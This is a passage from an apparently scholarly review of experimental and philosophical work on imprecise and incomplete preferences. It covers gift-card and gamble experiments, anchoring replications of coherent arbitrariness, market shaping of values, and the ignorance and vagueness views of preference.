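x is in C(S) if, for **every** option in C(S), the person has chosen x when that option was available.

The person never chooses the P-bet when they could have the P-bet plus ¥1, so the weaker axiom doesn't require them to accept it from the menu of three. But if someone would accept a bet against each of two others, and would accept either of those two from a menu of all three, the axiom requires them to accept the first bet from that menu too. Eliaz and Ok proved that anyone who satisfies the axiom chooses as if they had a possibly incomplete preference order and rejected only options that were worse than something else on the menu.

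Ok and Tserenjigmid apply the same reasoning to people whose choices vary, by treating any option a person sometimes picks as acceptable. Suppose someone picks x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always picks y over z. They cannot be indifferent both between x and y and between x and z, because they would then be indifferent between y and z too. However, an option picked once in a hundred times counts as acceptable under this method, just like one picked half the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid accept that the rare pick is more likely to be a mistake or a change of mood, so they regard their conditions as necessary for indecision but not sufficient.

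Experiments usually record only one choice per menu, which hides the rest of C(S). Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, instead let people choose several options. Participants saw 50 menus, each with two to four options from six pairs of gift cards, and each pair was worth £20. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random. Participants who had chosen everything on it received a random pair from it, so it was risky to select an option they liked less than another. The others made a final choice from the menu, and lost some of their cash payment if they chose a pair they had not selected earlier.

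In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026), Gerasimou combines this with a second treatment, in which people could also avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. Three models, one of utility maximisation and two of incomplete preferences, explained the choices of about 55% of participants well. Utility maximisation was the best model for 33% of participants, and incomplete preferences for 22%. The people with incomplete preferences often showed the difference between indifference and indecision that the theory predicts.

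"Explained well" allows for many exceptions. In the 2021 analysis, Gerasimou counted a person as a utility maximiser if removing up to 15 of their 50 choices made the rest consistent. This standard is still far from chance, since all 10,000 simulated random choosers needed at least 25 removals. Of the 100 people who met it, 83% were indifferent between at least two pairs of cards. Indifference is therefore common too, and an experimenter should not take every tie as a sign of imprecision.

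### Letting people answer "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people report indifference separately from not knowing their preference. In their main online experiment, 639 participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Another paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. Participants compared each of these two with 25 gambles and could answer that they ranked either gamble higher, ranked them exactly the same, or did not know.

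The payment scheme gave participants a reason to admit doubt. An algorithm used their rankings to estimate their preferences, predicted which of two other gambles they would like better, and paid them according to that gamble. It ignored every question they had answered with "I don't know". Participants could therefore improve the prediction by reporting real preferences and avoid making it worse with a guess. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants little about the algorithm and concede that, in theory, some people might gain by answering dishonestly. But the answers hardly changed when the researchers tried a very different algorithm.

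In the main experiment, 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but this was the answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants who gave it did so 3.3 times out of 50 on average, and nobody did so more than 17 times. This is much less doubt than in Nottingham, where 87% of participants reported a range for a typical bet. Part of the gap may be because every participant in Nottingham worked through a table of amounts of money around a bet's value. Many of Nielsen and Rigotti's comparisons were also easier. For example, people preferred the alternative over the $14 gamble 77% of the time.

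People did not seem to confuse doubt with indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two copies the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. Nielsen and Rigotti then hid some of the payoffs from a new group of 200 people. When both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb and different unknown amounts if it was, 36% said they did not know. When the payoffs were complicated formulas with unknown terms, about half did. In this group, 76% gave that answer at least once, so most people are willing to admit doubt when they have a good reason.

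Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether people's doubts were consistent with their other answers. Someone who cannot rank a gamble against the $14 gamble should not prefer the $14 gamble to one that pays more than the first gamble in both cases. When people had a clear preference in such comparisons, it was in the right direction 87% of the time, and for gambles that paid less, 78% of the time. But the figures were almost the same, at 89% and 79%, when people had ranked the original pair exactly equal. These percentages also exclude comparisons without a clear preference, so they don't measure how often doubt survived a small improvement.

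**Tastes or beliefs.** A participant might not know how likely a verb was or how much risk they wanted to take. At the end, 47% said they were unsure of the probability, and their ranges for it averaged 19 percentage points. Of this group, 43% had said "I don't know" about at least one pair of gambles, compared with 36% of those who were sure of the probability. People with wider ranges were no more likely to say "I don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new participants and told them the probability, which was either one third or one half. This time 37% expressed doubt, almost the same share as before. Most of the doubt in this experiment was therefore about tastes, and more information about the odds would not have removed it.

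The same people also compared the same gambles in a forced choice, without the "exactly the same" and "I don't know" answers, and were less consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti found violations of transitivity in 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of the clear preferences that people stated when they had all four answers, or 3.3% if ties count too. Of the forced-choice violations, 29% involved a pair that the person had called equal or unknown when those answers were available. But so did 22% of the consistent choices, so doubt and indifference explain only a small part of the inconsistency.

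Participants sometimes stated a clear preference and then picked the other gamble when they had to choose. This happened in 14% of cases, and 95% of people did it at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti call it indirectly revealed incompleteness. When people who said "I don't know" are also counted, 98% had incomplete preferences.

This figure is better read as an upper limit. Suppose someone states a clear preference in 45 comparisons and reverses 5% of them by accident. The chance that they reverse at least one is

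1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%

People also made mistakes fairly often, failing to rank a gamble higher 11% of the time when it paid more than the other whatever the word was. The differences between questions are better evidence of hidden doubt. The comparisons that people reversed most often were also those to which others most often answered "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two main gambles. But people with exact values would also make more mistakes when two gambles were close in value, and might answer "I don't know" to those comparisons.

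### Doubt or a taste for randomising

Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same questions repeatedly, and most varied their answers (*Stochastic choice and preferences for randomization*, 2017). An indifferent person might do this too, since they would lose nothing by it.

A range of sums is more informative than a single pair of options, because someone who is indifferent between a bet and ¥12 cannot also be indifferent between the bet and ¥13. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave students a table in which one option stayed the same and the other improved from row to row. In each row, students wrote a number from 0 to 10 to set their chances of getting each option. Writing 0 or 10 gave them one option for certain, and writing 5 gave them an even chance of each.

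About three quarters of the 148 students randomised over a range of values in at least two of three tables, and 21% never did. Those who randomised did so in about half the rows on average. For an even chance of $20 or nothing, 73% of students had a range that extended above $10, the average payoff. A risk-averse person would take any sure sum above $10, so these students either were not consistently risk-averse or were unsure how much risk they wanted.

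The same students also filled in ordinary tables, in which they had to choose one option in every row. On average, their answers fell near the middle of their ranges, as the containment claim predicts. But an average can fall there even when some people's answers are outside their own range, as many were in the Chinese experiment.

These ranges rule out exact indifference, but they don't rule out a simple taste for mixtures, which some versions of prospect theory allow. Agranov and Ortoleva add that people may let chance decide because they fear regret.

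Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate doubt from a taste for randomising. Participants compared lotteries with known odds to a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown contents. About half made choices that conflict with any theory that assumes both complete preferences and certainty independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same sure outcome does not change how a person ranks them. To find out why, Cettolin and Riedl measured how much participants would pay to randomise. Someone who prefers a mixture to either option should pay at least a little for it, while someone who cannot rank the options has no reason to.

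Of the people with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they had a taste for randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. If these shares apply to the whole first group, about a quarter of all participants showed clear signs of incomplete preferences. In further experiments, Cettolin and Riedl ruled out several other causes, including mistakes and regret.

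In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) used a test that does not depend on payments for randomising. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and offered bets on which shape was larger. For each bet, students stated what chance of winning the same prize would be as good as the bet, and they could answer with an interval. If a randomly drawn lottery's chance of winning fell inside the interval, the student received the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

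Suppose a student states an interval of 45% to 55% for both bets. If they can rank every option, the argument runs as follows:

1. They accept an equal mixture of the left bet and a 55% lottery, so they must like it at least as much as the 55% lottery.
2. The same is true of an equal mixture of the right bet and the 55% lottery.
3. A person who likes to hedge should therefore like an equal mixture of these two mixtures at least as much as the 55% lottery.
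4. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the combined mixture wins with a probability of ½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%.

If the student could rank the options, they would have to like a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as much as a 55% chance, which is absurd. A taste for hedging cannot explain their answers. A student who cannot rank the options avoids the contradiction, because they can accept a mixture without liking it at least as much as the lottery.

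Students stated at least one interval in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those, or about one sixth of all rounds, their answers conflicted with even a very general theory of complete preferences and hedging. In just over half of all rounds, their answers were consistent with exact beliefs. The experiment is strong evidence that a taste for hedging does not explain all randomisation, but it concerns doubt about facts. Every student wanted to bet on the larger shape, so the results offer little evidence about doubt over how much risk to take.

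### Signs of doubt and their rival explanations

Experimenters look for four main signs that a person cannot rank two options. Each has at least one explanation that does not involve imprecise preferences:

| Sign | Rival explanations |
|---|---|
| A small improvement does not settle the choice | The person has exact values but cannot notice small differences |
| The person puts off the choice | They hope to learn more, want to stay flexible or dislike every option |
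| They pay to avoid choosing | They enjoy randomising or fear regret |
| They answer slowly | The options are close in value, or the answer takes longer to enter |

Just-noticeable differences are the main problem for the small-improvement test. If someone notices only differences of more than ¥3, an extra ¥1 will not settle their choice between two bets they value almost equally. An experimenter can check this by offering the P-bet plus ¥1 against the plain P-bet. A person who takes the extra ¥1 has noticed it, so a single threshold for all comparisons cannot explain why adding ¥1 to the P-bet doesn't settle the choice between it and the $-bet. But ¥1 is easier to notice when two options are otherwise identical, so the threshold may be higher for bets that differ in several ways.

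Nielsen and Rigotti's data give some further evidence against thresholds. People tended to say "exactly the same" about gambles with similar payoffs and "I don't know" about gambles with very different ones. If they were unsure only because they failed to notice small differences, they should have said "I don't know" about similar gambles. This evidence is not conclusive, because two gambles with very different payoffs can still be close in value.

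Deferral has been harder to interpret. In the experiment behind *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants could pay a small cost to put off choosing a headset until the end of the session, and 35% did so at least once. For most of them, incomplete preferences explained their choices better than utility maximisation did. But some participants who had to choose immediately seem to have learned what they liked during the experiment, without any new information. Others may have paid to defer because they expected to learn in the same way.

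Some of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants paid for a coin toss, which suggests a taste for randomising more than it suggests doubt. On Cettolin and Riedl's reasoning, people who randomise but refuse to pay are likely to have incomplete preferences. The students in China had to pay to make the choice themselves, so they could randomise without strongly wishing to. People's own explanations point towards doubt. Agranov and Ortoleva report that when Dwenger and colleagues asked participants why they had randomised, only a small group mentioned regret, and most gave answers that suggested incomplete preferences.

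Response times are the weakest of the four signs. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants took 10.5 seconds on average to say "I don't know", 9.7 to call two gambles equal and 8.8 to state a preference, but neither answer was significantly slower than stating a preference. When the same people had to choose, they took almost exactly as long over pairs they had answered "I don't know" to as over the others. Halevy and colleagues found that students spent more time on rounds in which they stated an interval. Gerasimou's participants took 7.6 seconds to select both options from a pair and 5.8 to select one, but Gerasimou points out that ticking a second box also takes time.

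## Do experience and markets narrow the range?

People may be unsure what an option is worth to them only because they have never had to value it. If so, their doubt should shrink with practice, and imprecision would matter little for things people buy every week.

Charles Plott, who had confirmed preference reversals with David Grether in 1979, proposed a well-known version of this idea in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but cannot act on them until they discover them through practice, feedback and real incentives. A person's imprecision range should therefore narrow towards a value they already had, whatever prices they saw along the way.

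*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) argues that a person's first answer can be arbitrary and that later answers follow from it. Experience would then make people consistent without helping them discover a value they already held.

### Orderly prices around an arbitrary level

In their first experiment, 55 business students at MIT looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

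The digits affected students' offers, though they should not have. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the other five products, the top fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.2 times as much as the bottom fifth. Yet students agreed about which products were better. More than 95% priced the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

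Ariely and colleagues then chose an unpleasant noise, because it has no market price and people could fully experience it before valuing it. In the second experiment, 132 people heard a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. One group considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered the same question for 50 cents, and a third was not asked. Over nine rounds, everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, with a financial incentive to be honest.

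On average, people asked for 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 44 cents in the group without a suggested price and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. They asked for more money for longer noises. But the gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds, even though participants heard the noise again whenever they sold at the random price.

A third experiment, with 90 students and noises ten times as long, shows how prices can be orderly while their level is arbitrary. Some students valued the shortest noise first and others the longest:

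| Average price | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest noise first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest noise first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Both groups charged about the same for an extra 500 seconds ($3.37 and $3.15). But at every length, students who started with the shortest noise asked for nearly $2 more. In the first round, students had little idea what to ask, so their prices for 100 and 600 seconds were not very different. They then adjusted their later prices up or down from that first one. An economist who saw only one row of the table would see a sensible relationship between price and length, and might conclude that these students knew what their time and comfort were worth.

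The social security number also affected prices in this experiment, but it did not affect how annoying students found the noise compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. The students therefore seem to have been unsure how much money would make up for the annoyance. The same thing happened without money in another experiment, where people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

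### How an arbitrary answer can narrow a range

Coherent arbitrariness is closer to the imprecision view than its name suggests. Ariely and colleagues think that people probably have a range of acceptable prices for a product and could decide either way only at prices inside it. In their example, someone would pay $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. Asked whether they would buy the ordinary wine for $25, this person could say yes or no.

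If they say yes, then to be consistent they must now value the ordinary wine at $25 to $30 and the rare one at $25 to $50. If they say no, the ordinary wine is worth $5 to $25 to them. Either answer narrows the range for the ordinary wine, even though the person has learned nothing about the wine or their own tastes. A narrower range is therefore not enough to show that someone has discovered a preference.

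The fifth experiment gives some evidence that this happens. In it, 44 students heard three different noises and said whether they would hear each one again for a certain sum. The sums rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 cents for others. In the first round, 55% accepted 10 cents and 73% accepted 90 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the third round, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90 cents.

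Students seem to have become surer about how much was enough, but the amount depended on the first sum they were given. For the last noise, those who had begun with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had begun with 90 cents asked for 63. The latest sum would have pushed the two groups in the other direction, so the first mattered more. We would expect this if ranges narrowed around an arbitrary point. But the groups were small, and 90 cents may have looked generous after offers of 10 and 50 cents.

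### Do the anchoring results hold up?

An anchor is a number that influences a later estimate. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the first experiment with students in a UCLA laboratory and found much weaker effects. They used similar products, but a computer generated the anchors. The table compares the average prices given by people with the highest and lowest anchors. A ratio of 1 means both groups gave the same average price.

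| Experiment | People | Price with highest anchors ÷ price with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Original, buying products | 55 | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| UCLA, selling products | 79 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| UCLA, buying products | 78 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| UCLA, selling products, shorter instructions | 79 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| UCLA, selling lotteries | 108 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

The ratio of 3.1 was for a financial calculator, and the other five products in that experiment had ratios of 1.4 or less. When people were buying the calculator instead of selling it, the ratio was 0.7, so the high figure was probably a fluke. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small for products, and found no significant effect for lotteries.

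The type of anchor may explain part of the difference. People can see that a computer's number is random, but they may think their social security number is meaningful. Fudenberg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a third of participants thought an anchor based on this number was informative.

The lottery results are particularly relevant to the imprecision view because the anchors moved prices by much less than the width of a typical range. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, people with the lowest anchors asked for $42 on average and those with the highest asked for $50. At Nottingham, ranges for such bets were around a quarter of the gap between the prizes, which would be $25 here. People can therefore be unsure about a bet without being easily influenced by any number they happen to see.

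In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the second noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Average prices were 19.6 cents in the 10-cent group and 25.2 cents in the 50-cent group, a difference of 29%, compared with 50% in the original. The difference was not statistically significant. Like Ariely and colleagues, they counted all prices above 100 cents as 101 cents. Without this cap, the two averages were almost identical.

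To compare the experiments, we can divide each difference by the standard deviation of the prices:

| | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.50 to 1.38 |
| Bologna | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.71 |

In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) object that the second interval includes both no effect and a fairly large one. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents would have hidden small differences. The noise's length also had a smaller effect in Bologna, and relative to that effect, anchoring mattered about as much as in the original.

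Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.3 to 0.9. This is only a rough guide, because two experiments with such different results may not be measuring the same effect. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined earlier data with new replications. They describe a wider literature in which anchors reliably influence estimates of facts, but studies of their influence on preferences have also had inconsistent results.

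The Bologna results also give some support to coherent arbitrariness that does not depend on the anchors. In all three groups, students who started with the shortest noise asked for more than those who started with the longest, with averages across the groups of about 26 and 20 cents. This gap is slightly larger than the one between the two anchors and in the same direction as in the original third experiment. So the first price a person states may influence later prices more than a number the experimenter mentions.

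### What can a market correct?

People might correct an arbitrary first price once they start trading. Inconsistent behaviour tends to become rarer in repeated markets, and Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, distinguish two possible reasons. People may be learning to act on preferences they already had, or their preferences may be adjusting to the prices they see (the shaping hypothesis). Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two, using the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept.

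The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart because both predict that traders will behave more alike, but they differ on who should change their answers. If people are correcting mistakes, the changes should come mostly from those whose prices were close to the market price. For example, a seller who would accept ¥12 for a bet but asks for ¥16 misses a good sale only if the market price is between the two. If prices shape preferences, everyone who sees the market price may move towards it.

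Economists call the pressure to correct costly mistakes market discipline. It works well for someone with an exact value, but much less so for someone with a range. Suppose a seller's range for a bet is ¥9 to ¥17. If they ask for ¥16 and miss a sale at ¥14, they have no clear reason to regret missing it, because they are unsure whether they would rather have ¥14 or the bet. If they ask for ¥22 and miss a sale at ¥20, they have made a clear mistake, because ¥20 is above their range. Market discipline can therefore push answers back into the range, but it gives people little reason to settle on one value within it. For the range to narrow, people would have to learn something else, such as how they feel when they play the bet and lose.

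Ariely and colleagues tested whether a market would remove the effect of an anchor. They divided 53 students into eight groups. Before the auction, students considered whether they would listen to the noise for either 10 cents or $1. The students in each group then bid against each other to be paid for listening. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. For 60 seconds of noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the groups with the 10-cent anchor and $2.11 in those with the $1 anchor.

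The two sets of groups did not move closer together over nine rounds, but bids became more similar within seven of the eight groups. Students could see their whole group's bids on a board and adjust to each other, and all members of a group had started from the same anchor. Each market seems to have settled on its own price, which counts against the idea that people were discovering values they already had.

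In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the experimenters separated the influence of price cues from that of market discipline. They used markets in which people do best to state their true values. They changed the prices that some participants expected, and also observed markets in which prices drifted apart without intervention. Both the expected prices and the drift affected how much people said the goods were worth to them. These effects lasted to varying degrees as people gained experience, so the evidence supports the view that markets shape preferences but doesn't show that the effect is always permanent.

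This is a serious problem for the strong version of the discovered preference hypothesis, under which people's final values should not depend on the prices they saw. A weaker version could still be true, in which some people have exact values for some goods and discover them, while others have wide ranges and adjust their values toward market prices.

### Do reversals become rarer or more balanced?

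If practice narrows people's ranges, it should also reduce preference reversals. The early evidence is mixed. In a 1971 experiment that Braga reviews, Harold Lindman had people repeat the tasks several times, and by the sixth time their prices agreed better with their choices. In 1982 Werner Pommerehne and colleagues let people play one of their decisions for real between two rounds. Reversals were slightly less common in the second round, but the change was not statistically significant.

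The number of standard reversals can fall even if people still contradict themselves often. Suppose that before practice 40 out of 100 people make the standard reversal and 4 make the opposite one. If both numbers fall close to zero, people have become more consistent. If there are 15 of each afterwards, their contradictions no longer run mainly in one direction. Practice has then removed whatever raised the price of the $-bet, but much of the doubt may remain.

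Some experiments found the second pattern. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, notes that standard and opposite reversals became about equally common after repetition and feedback. He models people who have several preference orders and pick one at random for each decision. This model easily produces balanced reversals, but it can produce the usual imbalance only with assumptions that are hard to justify. The model may therefore describe experienced people better than beginners.

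A market could create reversals as well as remove them, because following the market price does not necessarily make people's choices and prices agree. Suppose the market price is ¥14 for the P-bet and ¥21 for the $-bet. Anyone who copies both prices but chooses the P-bet will make the standard reversal, even if their choices and prices agreed before. If the market prices were ¥15 for the P-bet and ¥12 for the $-bet, anyone who copied them and chose the $-bet would make the opposite reversal.

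Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, ran two experiments on preference reversals in repeated auctions. One mechanism they examined was a tendency to move bids towards earlier market prices. Experience removed some inconsistencies but introduced others, which is hard to explain if people are only discovering consistent preferences.

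### Why steadier answers do not show a narrower range

Someone whose range for a bet is ¥9 to ¥17 might price it at ¥11, then ¥16, then ¥12. After seeing it trade at ¥13, they might say ¥13 every time but still be unsure whether they prefer the bet to ¥10 or to ¥16. The market price has only given them a completion rule, a way to pick one price from the range. Repeating their own first answer would have made their answers just as consistent.

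The same applies to a group. If eight people with different ranges all copy the market price, their bids will be identical, although none of them has become surer about the bet.

Some procedures also prevent people from showing that they are still unsure. In the second noise experiment, after a person named a price, a computer asked whether they would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more. If they did not refuse the lower sum and accept the higher one, the computer told them to reconsider. Someone who was unsure about every sum from 30 to 60 cents had to answer as if they were unsure about a range of less than 10 cents.

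To find out whether experience narrows the range, an experimenter needs to measure the range itself before and after people trade. The Nottingham table, with its "not sure" column, would be suitable. In the Nottingham experiment, ranges did not consistently narrow when people repeated a bet, but people did not trade the bet or see a market price between repetitions.

After the first measurement, the experimenter could assign people at random to one of four groups. Two groups would trade the bet in markets with different prices, such as ¥11 and ¥15. The experimenter could control these prices with computer traders, and tell participants that the computers' bids contain no information about the bet. A third group would play the bet just as often without seeing any price, to show what practice does alone. A fourth would spend the time on something else. For a person whose range is ¥9 to ¥17,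 the possible results in the two markets would be:

| What happens | Range after trading at ¥11 | Range after trading at ¥15 | Stated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person discovers an earlier value, such as ¥13 | ¥12 to ¥14 | ¥12 to ¥14 | Near ¥13 in both markets |
| The range narrows around the market price | ¥10 to ¥12 | ¥14 to ¥16 | Near the market price |
| The person copies the price but is still unsure | ¥9 to ¥17 | ¥9 to ¥17 | Near the market price |
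| Nothing changes | ¥9 to ¥17 | ¥9 to ¥17 | As varied as before |

A person's first trading experience can be in only one of the two markets, so the experimenter would compare the average change in each group. The experimenter would need to measure both stated values and the width of the range, because stated values alone could not distinguish the second result from the third, and width alone could not distinguish the first from the second.

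People might also report less doubt after trading because they want to seem experienced. The experimenter could check this by measuring their randomisation ranges, as in the Chinese experiment. If people say they are sure but still let chance decide over the same range of sums, their doubt has probably not gone away.

A fifth group could trade at a price outside most people's ranges, such as ¥22. People who had been sure they preferred ¥20 to the bet might then become unsure. If so, the market would have changed part of their stable core, and the containment claim would fail for experience as well as for the way a question is asked. Measuring everyone's ranges again a few weeks later, without reminding them of the price, would show whether the ranges had moved or people had only been remembering the price.

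## Is there an exact value that people fail to know?

Suppose someone has played a bet many times and still cannot say whether they prefer it to sums between ¥9 and ¥17. On the ignorance view, which some economists hold, the bet has an exact value to them, perhaps ¥13, but they have only noisy access to it. On the indeterminacy views, which come mostly from philosophers, no sum is exactly as good as the bet, so they have nothing to find out. In both cases they would mark the same rows of the Nottingham table "not sure".

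### Judging money by eye

When people judge quickly which of two clouds has more dots, their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers, not the difference. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people often use the same rough sense of size to judge bets, even though they can read the prizes exactly. They do not expect anyone to confuse a sure $20 with a sure $22, but deciding whether a 58% chance of $22 beats a sure $11 is harder, and many people will go by impression instead of calculating.

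In their model, a person compares a sure sum C with a chance p of winning X. Each sum leaves an impression, r, which varies randomly around the logarithm of the true figure:

r_X ~ N(log X, ν²) and r_C ~ N(log C, ν²)

Here ν is the amount of noise. The person also has some idea of which sums are likely to come up, and σ measures how widely they expect the logarithms of those sums to vary. An impression of an unusually large sum is probably too high, so a sensible person corrects for this by giving each impression a weight of

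β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

They take the bet if log p + β·r_X is greater than β·r_C. Because the impressions are random, their choices are too:

Probability of taking the bet = Φ[(log(X/C) − (1/β)·log(1/p)) / (√2·ν)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero. So the person takes the bet half the time when C = X·p^(1/β). This is the same as the formula for the certainty equivalent of someone with a power utility and an exponent of β. A person who only wants the highest average payoff will therefore seem to dislike risk, and the noisier their impressions are, the more they will seem to dislike it. For the P-bet (a 70% chance of ¥24) and the $-bet (a 25% chance of ¥80), the model gives these values:

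| Noise | β | P-bet | $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | ¥16.80 | ¥20.00 |
| ν is one third of σ | 0.9 | ¥16.15 | ¥17.14 |
| ν equals σ | 0.5 | ¥11.76 | ¥5.00 |

The first and last rows match the two utilities at the ends of the set used in earlier sections, so differences in noise can look exactly like differences in taste.

To test the model, Khaw and colleagues had 20 students at Columbia University each make several hundred choices between a sure sum and a 58% chance of a larger one. They used awkward amounts such as $7.85 to discourage mental arithmetic. As the model predicts, how often students took the bet depended almost entirely on the ratio between the two sums rather than their size, although the fit was worse for the highest sure sum, $31.40. Students whose choices were more random tended to be more averse to risk. Khaw and colleagues add that Garcia and colleagues later found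 the same link, and that both traits were correlated with a separate measure of how imprecisely people represent numbers. This is strong evidence for the ignorance view, because there is no obvious reason why a real taste for caution should depend on how well someone judges numbers.

The basic model does not explain why the $-bet has such a wide range. It assumes the same noise for every sum, so both bets should have ranges of the same width relative to their value. In the 2007 Australian experiment, however, the typical range was about 80% of the midpoint for the $-bet and about 50% for the P-bet. Explaining this difference would also require people to have a noisy sense of the probabilities, which Khaw and colleagues allow for in an extension of the model.

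### How sure are you that you value it at that?

In the main experiment on bets in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked 500 people to value chances from 1% to 99% of winning between $15 and $25. After each answer, people stated how certain they were that the bet was worth within 50 cents of that amount to them. Enke and Graeber treat any answer below 100% as a sign of cognitive uncertainty, which they define as doubt about which decision would maximise one's own expected utility. People reported some doubt in more than 80% of their decisions.

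In their model, a person who has trouble working out a value falls back partly on a default, the answer they would give without thinking:

average answer = λ × exact value + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ falls as the noise increases, and the default lies somewhere in the middle of the scale. People should therefore overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, a well-known pattern that economists usually attribute to a fixed way of weighting probabilities. Enke and Graeber found that the pattern became stronger as people's uncertainty increased. When people were completely certain, the typical answer showed almost no sign of the pattern. Writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions made people less certain and the pattern stronger, so at least part of the pattern comes from the difficulty of the problem rather than from taste.

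The same formula can produce both patterns of preference reversal in people with exact values. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the default is the middle of the permissible answers. For answers in money, the default is ¥12 for the P-bet and ¥40 for the $-bet. For answers given as a chance of winning ¥100, it is 35% for the P-bet and 12.5% for the $-bet. A person with an exponent of 0.8 prefers the P-bet, while a person with an exponent of 0.9 prefers the $-bet.

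| | Exact value of P-bet | Exact value of $-bet | Stated value of P-bet | Stated value of $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.8, in money | ¥15.37 | ¥14.14 | ¥15.03 | ¥16.73 |
| Exponent 0.9, as a chance of ¥100 | 19.4% | 20.5% | 20.9% | 19.7% |

If both people choose according to their exact values, the first makes the standard reversal and the second makes the opposite one. Errors symmetric around an exact value could not explain the Australian results, but the ignorance view does not require symmetry.

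However, Enke and Graeber's question assumes that people have an exact value, which is what the ignorance view has to prove. They asked people whether they "actually value" a bet at about the figure they had given, so someone with no exact value could only answer with a low percentage. They also list several possible sources of doubt, including poor arithmetic and not knowing one's own preferences, and accept that their measure cannot tell these sources apart.

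### Views on which there is nothing to know

Philosophers usually ask which of two options is better, not which a person prefers, but their arguments also apply to how good an option is for a particular person. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) counts Raz among the philosophers who think that even someone who knew everything could not rank such options. Her own example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was more creative in some respects, and it seems no further fact about music or painting would settle who was more creative overall.

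Chang agrees that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative and that they were not equally creative, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. One of her arguments starts with a very bad painter, who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and makes the painter more creative in small steps until they match Michelangelo. No single step seems enough to make the painter incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague, and that arguments of this form are unreliable for vague words. For example, removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but it does not follow that a single grain is a heap.

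John Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* argues that vagueness explains all such cases. Some colours are definitely redder than a reddish orange, some are definitely not, and some are borderline. "Better" has borderline cases too. On the theory of vagueness that Broome uses, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. A set of utilities works the same way if we treat each utility as a sharpening. "The P-bet is better than the $-bet" is true for exponents below 0.855 and false for those above, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But it is definitely true that the P-bet is better, worse or equally good, because each exponent makes one of the three true.

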